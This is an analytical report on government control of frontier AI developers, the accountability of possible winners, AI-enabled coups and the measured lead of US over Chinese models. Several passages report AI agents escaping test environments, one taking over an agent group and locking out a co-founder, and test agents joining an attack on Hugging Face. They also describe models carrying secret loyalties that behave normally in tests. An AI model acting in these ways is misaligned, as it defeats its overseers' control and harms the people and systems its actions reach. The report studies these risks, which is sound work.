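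The episode is the clearest evidence that a government can overrule a leading developer quickly. Anthropic disagreed with the directive but obeyed it the same evening. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Brad Carson, president of ARI, told MeriTalk that such decisions needed protection from impulse and political favouritism (*Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*).

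The order gave officials only limited control. They got no copy of the model and no say over what Anthropic built next, and the order worked only because Anthropic had kept the weights private. The ban on foreign employees could matter more in the long run, since a similar order lasting months might stop some of a laboratory's staff from working on its best system.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

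The administration went back to voluntary measures in September. On the 29th, leaders of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. They agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to stop their tools from breaking into other systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump described the Accord as "morally binding", but it appears to have no legal force. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* does not list Microsoft or Amazon among the signatories, although both rent chips to leading developers.

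On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who are supposed to coordinate the government's work on AI and keep the United States in the lead. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

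The Force's first case involved Anthropic, which disclosed in October that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August. The model was meant to fill in a practice form and looked for the real one when the practice page failed to load. The department processed none of the applications (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The Force then told developers to report such incidents immediately.

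At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter, asked Michael to build a reporting system, and commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account that members did not discuss new laws or rules. The Force has 120 days from the charter's adoption, until 12 February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play. On 16 October three federal agencies published voluntary advice on preparing for and responding to incidents.

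Progress since then has been modest. At a meeting on 12 November, Michael reported on national standards for disclosing incidents. Members also discussed how to encourage banks and energy companies to report AI-powered cyberattacks without fear of legal trouble, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to coordinate investigations involving AI, which will be the department's main contact with the Force (The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)).

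The Force's authority is still unclear. Senator Mark Warner complained in October that nobody knew whether Clayton's new role would include setting safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Some of the Force's leaders can act through their main jobs. Ferguson's commission, for example, can take companies to court. Better reporting would also make the stronger means easier to use, because officials can't intervene in a project if they don't know what is happening inside it. OpenAI and other companies took weeks or months to disclose several cases of AI agents breaking out of their test environments.

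### Compulsion, seizure and a state project

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants the government to use the Defense Production Act, which he calls the "lever of victory", to take the AI companies from their owners. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fill them before other orders. The government could probably use it to get computing time, or a model that a company already sells, ahead of other customers. It is less clear whether officials could order a company to make something new, such as a version of Claude without its restrictions.

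Priority contracts also leave the owners in place. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress to do so. A president who seized an AI company would face that precedent, and the Constitution requires fair compensation for private property the government takes. Ackerman thinks the owners should get nothing, but he acknowledges that France paid very large sums when it nationalised industries in the 1980s. The leading AI companies would probably cost far more.

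Even if a government lawfully seized the leading project, it might not gain control of the hardware. If it took over OpenAI or Anthropic, it would also need the cooperation of the companies that rent them their chips. Separating Google DeepMind from the rest of Google would be difficult because the same data centres run Google's other products.

A state project built from nothing would avoid these disputes but would start far behind. In late 2025 Trump signed an order that created the Genesis Mission and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which built the first atomic bombs (quoted in Banyan Hill's *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*). But the order directs the Department of Energy to build a scientific research platform with universities, national laboratories and the AI companies themselves. A project meant to overtake those companies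 would probably have to take their chips first.

### The Chinese state's hold over its developers

China's government would face fewer legal obstacles. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion. In 2020 regulators stopped the share offering of Ant Group, a financial company linked to Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. State bodies have bought 1% stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and ByteDance, and these stakes reportedly come with a board seat. Beijing has also proposed export rules for AI.

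Beijing could probably take over a laboratory faster than Washington could, because a Chinese developer could not count on a court to strike down an order like the one Anthropic got in February. But DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu still compete with one another, and there is no public sign that the state has merged them into one project.

The Chinese state has more control over its AI developers than the American government has over its own, but the Chinese developers are further from the frontier. Merging them would pool their chips, but they would still have less compute than Google alone. Seizing a single laboratory would give the state the lead only if that laboratory had already caught up through better algorithms or domestic chips.

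### Aschenbrenner's prediction

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought that superintelligence would be too important to national security for officials to leave it to a start-up, and that companies alone could not protect their secrets from Chinese spies. He expected the companies to join more or less voluntarily, perhaps on terms like those of defence manufacturers, and a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site.

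Aschenbrenner was right that security officials would become closely involved. The director of national intelligence now leads the government's work on AI, and the Commerce Department has used export law against a single model. Clayton explained the Force's purpose much as Aschenbrenner might have, telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

The rest of the prediction has been less accurate so far. Aschenbrenner expected the government to bring the leading laboratories into a government project, but the Pentagon has spent most of 2026 removing one of them from its systems. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, which makes such a project seem unlikely. The companies still do the research, choose the goals and own the results.

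The deadline is one or two years away, and policy can change quickly. The administration moved from voluntary testing to a compulsory shutdown in ten days because of a reported jailbreak. A serious attack or a sudden jump in capability could change policy more. By 2028, a closer partnership with companies that stay in private hands still looks more likely than a single national project, because it would give officials much of what they want without a fight over ownership.

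### Whether a government should take over

Ackerman argues for seizure on the grounds that a few executives control something as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction, and that the public cannot see what happens inside their companies. He points to a bill that Anthropic supports. By his account, it would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Smaller harms would not become legal, since people could still sue. But the bill shows that a company can help write the rules that bind it, which supports his argument about who holds power.

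During the Pentagon dispute, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current path, Futurism reported. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, predicted that technology companies would provoke nationalisation if they both took people's jobs and refused to help the military. A single government project could end the race among American companies and give researchers more time to make a system safe. But China might see such a project as a weapons programme and speed up its own AI development.

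Thierer opposes every form of state ownership, from full nationalisation to small stakes. He argues that markets show which ideas work because many companies try different things and some fail, whereas officials who owned the industry would have to pick the winners in advance. He would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

This argument is strongest against nationalising the whole industry and weaker at the frontier, where only a handful of companies can afford to compete and the market already offers little variety. Taxes and general rules may also work too slowly if one company is about to gain an advantage that nobody can undo. In that case, only a power to intervene directly would help. But a government that used this power to take the system would gain the same advantage, and it would still be unclear whether anyone could hold that government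 to account.

Kalash worries about conflicts of interest, because a state can't credibly own a company, buy from it and regulate it at the same time. He would let the government share in the profits but not decide what models may say. That would protect users from political interference, but it would do little to address Ackerman's fear, since the executives would stay in charge.

### Whether a state could run a laboratory without its staff

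The most practical objection to a takeover is that the researchers might leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign, and he was back within days. The board had the legal right to remove him but could not run the company without its staff. A government that seized a laboratory against the wishes of its employees could face the same problem.

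A modern project could reduce the loss by using contractors, leaving researchers with their present employers and pay. The Manhattan Project relied heavily on contractors, with the University of California running the Los Alamos laboratory and the chemical company DuPont building the plutonium works at Hanford. Security rules would still cause problems. The June directive cut off Anthropic's foreign employees in a single evening, and a secret state project would probably exclude many of them permanently.

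Automated research might remove the problem. If AI systems could do all the work of improving AI, a government would need only the weights, the chips and enough technicians to keep them running.

Partial automation would not be enough to make up for the loss of most of the staff. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and its models do 80% of the research work, while the staff are fully occupied with the other 20%. If 900 people leave, the human part of the work slows to a tenth of its former pace. If every project needs both parts, the whole laboratory soon slows by about as much, however many copies of the model it runs. The same would happen if the models did 95% of the work and the staff were still fully occupied with the rest. To avoid this slowdown, the government would have to find other people for the remaining tasks or get the models to do them.

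AI systems can already do some research of the highest quality. thezvi reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and that Claude later cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checked code to 76,000. But a person took part, and computers can't check whether a new training method is safe or worth a month of a data centre's time as they can check a proof. Hong's tests also suggest that current models can't replace an employee.

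Someone also has to stay in control of the agents. In an account that thezvi quotes, an agent running on OpenAI's Astra 6.2 took over a company's group of AI agents, froze the lead agent and locked a co-founder out of his main way of controlling them. Officials would struggle to handle something similar at a much larger scale if they had just dismissed or lost the people who built the system. The model might also refuse some of their requests, as Claude did at the Pentagon. Further training can weaken such refusals, but the government would need people who could do this training without damaging the model's other abilities.

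At present, a seized laboratory would depend on its staff, whose ability to leave gives them some power over whoever owns it. Full automation would remove that power. This would help a government run the laboratory alone, but it would also mean that the company's executives no longer needed the staff's consent.

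## How accountable each possible winner would be

Staff can check whoever controls a leading laboratory by resigning, and voters, judges, legislators, journalists, directors and regulators can also stop or remove a leader. An elected government faces more of these checks than any other likely winner, but they might not keep it accountable. Nearly every check relies on people to carry it out, and an actor with far superior AI might be able to do without those people.

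### What the checks depend on

A check works if someone can find out what a leader is doing, decide against it in time, and get others to enforce the decision.

| Check | Whom it binds today | What it depends on | Would it bind the holder of far superior AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Leaders of democracies | A fair vote, and officials who hand over power | Only if the vote comes before the leader can ignore it |
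| Courts | Democratic governments, companies, small groups | Quick rulings, and officials who obey them | Only while those who control force obey judges |
| Legislature | Democratic governments, and companies through new laws | Information and control of spending | Partly, if it has its own experts and AI systems |
| Press | Everyone, but much less under censorship | Sources and the freedom to publish | It could expose misuse but not stop it |
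| Board | Companies | Informed directors, and staff who follow them | Only while the executives need the company |
| Shareholders | Companies | Voting rights and the company's need for money | Weakly |
| Regulators and chip suppliers | Companies, small groups | The power to block sales or switch off hardware | Yes, until the holder can resist them |
| Rivals within the regime | Authoritarian leaders | Soldiers and officials who might change sides | Hardly, if AI replaces the soldiers and officials |
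| Staff who refuse or report | Everyone | The leader's need for their work, and someone to report to | Refusal would fail, but reports could still help others act |

Courts do constrain the US government, but slowly. Anthropic waited about six months for a court to rule in its favour against the Pentagon. A president who could use a superior system to take control within weeks would finish long before such a ruling. Congress can remove a president, but only with a majority of the House and two-thirds of the Senate, and its members can't object to a programme they don't know about. The Super Intelligence Force answers to the president, so it is not an independent check on him.

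An authoritarian leader has little to fear from voters or judges but still needs officers, police and officials. In China, senior members of the Communist Party could in principle turn against their leader if enough officers, police and officials supported them. AI that did the work of the security services would remove most of that danger.

A company has weaker internal checks than a democracy, but a government can make it withdraw a model, as happened to Anthropic in June. Nobody has that kind of authority over the US government. A company's accountability therefore comes largely from the state, and that accountability would disappear if the company became stronger than the state or won over the officials in charge.

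A small group is accountable to almost no one. If it works inside a company, colleagues may notice that it is using the system in unusual ways, and the company can require several people to approve access to the weights. An independent group is constrained only by the law, and the police would first have to learn that it had a dangerous system.

### How AI could replace the people a ruler needs

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine in *AI-Enabled Coups* how one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. They think that leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to do this, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

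The summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators rely on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government. If enough of them refuse, a coup fails. The paper considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. Once AI can also do the work of the soldiers and civil servants, a leader no longer needs their consent.

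The outcome depends on whom the AI obeys. A government could build systems that refuse illegal orders, as soldiers are supposed to. But a head of state could demand systems that obey only him, and an army of these would have no officers who might hesitate to fire on a crowd.

The loyalty could also be secret. Someone involved in training a model could make it serve them while it behaves normally in tests. An army that bought the model would depend on a system that served someone else. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to later ones.

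A leader might not need special loyalties if he and a few allies had sole access to the strongest system. For example, an executive could plan a takeover with an unreleased model while the government had a much weaker one. Automated research would make this more dangerous, because the gap between the two models could grow within months.

In Wiblin's *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025), Davidson says a tiny group could take power by turning an existing army against its government, building an AI-controlled force of its own, or winning an election and using AI to dismantle the checks on its power. An elected leader would not need a robot army at first, and each step might look legal, so opponents would struggle to agree on when to resist.

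### The proposed safeguards and the objections

Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best models with several outside parties. They also propose that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If one supplier had hidden a loyalty in its model, the government could use the other suppliers' models to resist it. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic works against this last proposal because it leaves the military with one fewer supplier.

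One objection is that the danger is remote. By Hong's tests, AI cannot yet replace an employee. A coup also needs physical force, and people can still cut the power to a data centre. But current models can already break into computers, and governments need time to write rules and develop audits. Leaders may also accept limits more readily before they know who would benefit from removing them.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who staged such a coup would have to trust the AI with force and could not easily use people to control it. A system with aims of its own could then take power. This risk gives a cautious leader a reason not to try, but it also makes a reckless leader's attempt more dangerous for everyone.

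It is also unclear who should decide what an AI refuses to do. Anthropic's restrictions on Claude worked somewhat like a soldier's duty to refuse an unlawful order, but they also covered uses that the Pentagon considered lawful, and nobody had elected Anthropic to set them. If the Pentagon had written the rules, it could have removed them whenever they prevented something it wanted to do. A legislature could set the limits in public and let outside auditors test whether the models follow them, which would at least keep the people who give the orders from deciding which ones an AI refuses.

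### What OpenAI's overseers can compel

OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public mission as well as profit. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the equity but controls the company through special shares.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed when it restructured, sets out the foundation's powers. The foundation's board appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's risk limits. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control.

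The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested a delay and that its questions had held up other releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, welcomed this but found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members had their own staff to help them oversee the company.

Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that they need help. In July about 700 of OpenAI's test agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents exchanging messages as early as May, and on 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The committee can use its veto only on things it has heard about, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told it before the attack.

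The power to block a release would also do little to stop an executive from using a model privately. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, so its authority may extend to internal use, but OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a safety and security decision.

Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which could make them reluctant to overrule it. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that the foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors were not on the company's board. Kolter was the first such director. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined its board and the committee in September 2026, and he attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026),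 Christiano wrote that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge companies by behaviour they can verify.

### What Anthropic's trust can compel

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees own no Anthropic stock, chooses most of the board. But according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and would have to act through the directors.

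Before the share sale, Anthropic gave its seven founders joint control of 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, each founder has one vote on how to use that block, so four who agree can usually decide, but Amodei can't do so alone.

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust fills three alone, and shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, fill three more. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust nominates the seventh director but needs the consent of a board committee, which the founders are likely to control. Neither side can therefore choose a majority without the other's cooperation. In The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Harvard law professor Jesse Fried said that the changes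 had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is run.

The trustees' independence is also hard to judge. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the founders helped select the first trustees and that the trust's governing agreement was still not public by October. Anthropic announced that one trustee, Tino Cuéllar, had left the trust to take a job at the company. A trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid conflict with the executives, though Cuéllar's move does not prove he was biased as a trustee.

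*As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who would have the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. On paper, OpenAI's overseers have a clearer right to stop a release than Anthropic's trustees, who would probably have to persuade or replace directors first, which takes time.

Even a clear right to remove a chief executive may fail under pressure. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, but staff, Microsoft and other investors made it take him back. Staff and investors protected him from the board in this case, although they are often counted as checks on a chief executive.

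### Staff and outside assessors

Directors need people who will tell them what is going on. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company believed they had shared it with an outside safety organisation. The three warned in an open letter that their dismissal could discourage others from speaking up. OpenAI replied that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that its investigation had found a more serious breach than the letter described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The evidence is not public, so outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees may become more cautious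 either way.

Outside assessors could be less vulnerable because the company does not employ them. In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. One of the four, Apollo Research, will publish two reports. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

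Apollo will test whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions. Davidson and colleagues also worry that a developer's own leaders could build hidden loyalties into its models. To find these, assessors would need to examine the training process without relying on those leaders to tell them where to look.

### One project or several

A government could combine the leading developers into a single project, which would be easier to monitor in some ways. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) compares this with keeping several projects. A single project would give spies fewer places to attack. But it might employ as many people as the companies it replaced, any of whom could leak secrets, and a government could also help several companies improve their security without merging them.

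If development were centralised, legislators would have only one project to inspect, but they could not compare it with others. A dissatisfied researcher could not move to a competitor, and no rival would have a system strong enough to resist a coup. Hadshar and Davidson, whose paper was published by the research institute Forethought, consider the overall effect very unclear but tentatively guess that centralisation would be bad because it would concentrate power.

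Several projects also mean several leaders who might attempt a coup. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of producing an attempt, and an attempt by the only project always succeeds. With one project, the risk of a successful coup is 5%. With five independent projects, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If rivals stop half of all attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 12%. Rivals have to stop roughly four in five to bring the risk back to 5%, and nine in ten to lower it to about 2.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that having several projects reduces the risk only if rivals can reliably stop a coup attempt. Five companies with similar systems might manage that, but four companies a year behind the leader probably would not.

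*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes building on existing companies. One or more corporations would develop AGI while people and governments around the world bought shares in them. The host government would set rules for responsible development, the companies would strengthen their internal governance, and owners would be better protected against seizure. States could add international agreements where feasible. In his preamble, Bostrom calls the present system an imperfect version of this model and says he is not very highly convinced of the proposal.

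The proposal would spread wealth more reliably than power. Anthropic's share sale is a partial test. Foreign investors can now own part of a leading developer, but the founders together outvote all other shareholders on ordinary matters. Shares with full voting rights would give investors more control, but most of it would go to rich investors. Foreign governments with large holdings might feel less need to build a rival system, but they would want information about the company, which could make its secrets harder to protect.

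Protection against seizure would reassure investors who fear that Washington might take their shares, but it would also make it harder for an elected government to intervene. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* explains that Bostrom relies on property rights because they are familiar and well tested, but nobody has tested them against an owner strong enough to ignore the courts. The proposal therefore depends on the government staying stronger than the company, which would be easier in a version with several companies.

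### When a government would be more accountable

A government winner would be more accountable than a company winner if people outside the executive could see how it used the system and overrule it in time. Congress would need its own experts and direct access to the system, and courts would have to hear urgent cases within days. The system would have to refuse orders to rig an election or attack political opponents, and no single official should be able to remove those refusals. Every citizen would then have some say over the system through elections, which no company offers.

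A company would be more accountable than a government whose leader ran the project in secret with systems loyal to him, because the company would still have competitors, and regulators could shut it down. A company under independent courts would also be more accountable than an authoritarian state, whose leader could use the system to end his last dependence on other people.

A leading company is easier to restrain than a government with the same system, as long as a government can stop the company within hours. If the company's system became powerful enough to resist the state, a democracy with working checks would be the safer winner, because little would then restrain the company except its founders' promises.

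## How long a lead lasts

Rivals can help restrain the holder of the best system only if their own systems are nearly as good. In 2026 the leading American companies usually matched one another within about two months, while most estimates put Chinese developers and open-weight models four to eight months behind. The estimates vary this widely because they depend on the test used. DeepSeek's own results showed its open-weight model V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier when it came out in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the same model and put it eight months behind.

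### How to measure a lead

The simplest way to measure a lead is to find an older model that scores about the same as the follower's and count the time between their releases. CAISI's eight-month figure is the time between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 and V4 Pro, which performed about as well.

CAISI combines many tests into one score by estimating an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that a model's chance of solving a task is 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). It then rescales the abilities so that 200 extra points triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, had 1,260 points and V4 Pro had 800. This 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

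Epoch AI measures the lead each day by taking the best open-weight model available and calculating how long ago the frontier passed its level. This can give a much shorter gap than comparing the release dates of similar models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general capability index when it came out on 20 April 2026, slightly better than GPT-5, which scored 150.0 and was more than eight months old. But GPT-5 had stayed at the top until Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 on 18 November, so the frontier had been ahead of Kimi K2.6 for only five months. The gap then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

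A lead can also be the time until a particular actor can use an adequate substitute for a specified capability, which is the measure Commey (2026) uses in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* A substitute might be adequate for finding flaws in software, for example, but not for repairing them. The wait also differs between actors, because a well-funded state agency can try routes to a substitute that a small hospital can't.

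Price affects whether a weaker model is adequate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran several models on a long simulated cyberattack. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro didn't get as far, but $85 would pay for about 70 runs.

All public measurements miss models that developers have not released. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a follower releases an equally capable model in August. The public gap is four months. If the follower released its model as soon as it was ready, the true lead was seven months. If the follower also held its model back for three months, the true lead was four months. Epoch AI warns that leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models, which is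 one reason its estimates may be too low. The error is probably larger for American companies, which sometimes delay a release for safety reasons or because the government asks them to. Moonshot, by comparison, offered Kimi K3 to customers on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July.

### The measured gaps

The main estimates for open-weight and Chinese models, which are largely the same models, are these:

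| Source | Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | Open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | Open models of April and June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
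| CAISI | Chinese and American models, five fields | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's figure of four months depends on a generous rule for when an open model has caught up with an older closed one. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled test results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the comparisons. If the open model's score had to be strictly higher, the average gap would be six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

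AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long series of steps, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may slightly underestimate them.

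Public tests tend to understate how far followers are behind the leader. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind American ones on tests with published questions, but eight to ten months behind on private tests (Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*). He suspects that Chinese laboratories "teach to the test", perhaps without meaning to. V4 Pro's results fit this pattern. It equalled GPT-5.5 at 96% in a mathematics competition with public questions, but scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% in CAISI's private software test.

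Private tests could also be biased against open models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that private testers often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make an open model look worse than it is. This is unlikely to explain the eight-month gap, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own rented hardware and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check its set-up.

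The most pessimistic estimate for Chinese developers in late 2026 is the least well supported. Tom's Hardware reported in November that they could fall up to nine months behind. It took Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models and argued that tighter chip rules and defences against distillation would widen the gap, but it cited no measurement for the nine-month figure. The article also cites Epoch AI for a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence", but that figure appears to be the October result for cybersecurity alone. A general lag of six to nine months is plausible, given CAISI's result in the spring, but nobody seems to have measured it directly since the new rules took effect.

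### Gaps among the American companies

The leading American companies are much closer to one another. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led Epoch AI's index for 23 days before OpenAI passed it with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Google retook the lead on 19 February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI regained it 14 days later. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, released in April, reached a level that Google had passed eight weeks earlier. The scores differed by only a point or two, well within the margin of error, so no company had a clear lead in general ability for most of that winter.

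Meta has shown that a company can rejoin this group quickly. Its Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April 2026, about two months after OpenAI and Anthropic released slightly better models. SpaceXAI had also passed the best Chinese model by September.

The pattern in cybersecurity is similar. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in its history of testing, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The best open-weight model was still well short of that level in July. If the public record is a fair guide, one American company's lead over the next usually lasts weeks or a few months. That record would not include a much better model that a company kept secret.

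### Whether leads are growing or shrinking

Followers have become faster over several years. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses results from the machine-learning test WeirdML, found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, though it did not fully catch up.

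In July 2026 the gap briefly seemed to have almost closed. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the new gap at a couple of weeks. According to the article, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six- to eight-month lag. Fable 5 had come out in early June, so the frontier had been ahead for about five weeks.

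Kimi K3 was far behind on cybersecurity, though. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which a model had to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, the most serious result, while the strongest American models did so in an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models. It did complete all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, so a model well behind the leaders can still be dangerous.

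Kimi K3 also lost its high ranking, dropping to ninth by September as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released newer models (The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026)). In NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the technology executive Srinivas Padmanabhuni had predicted that the gap between Chinese and US AI, which had shrunk from ten months to four, would soon disappear. He based this trend on AISI's cyber tests, but Epoch AI later estimated the cyber gap at six to seven months, which doesn't continue the trend.

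Other evidence still suggests that the gap is narrowing. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the gap on LiveBench, a set of public tests, fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and 3% in the autumn. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. But this is one set of tests, and good models' scores bunch together near the maximum.

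On the Intelligence Index, by contrast, the gap between the best American and Chinese models has widened. In June it was 9 points, with Fable 5 at 60 and GLM-5.2 at 51, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). By late November it had doubled to 18 points, a larger increase than the index's change of method is likely to explain.

CAISI had already argued in May that the American lead was growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* replied that the agency probably had a political agenda and that the Intelligence Index showed a roughly constant gap at the time. Together, the results suggest that Chinese developers gained ground until about July and have lost some since. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said in June that his company could match Fable before the first quarter of 2027 (Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic,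 OpenAI* (2026)). That looks unlikely now that Zhipu's releases are behind schedule.

The gap in ability can grow even if the lead in months stays the same. If the frontier advances by one index point a month, a six-month lead equals six points. If automated research doubled that pace, the same lead would equal twelve.

### How followers catch up

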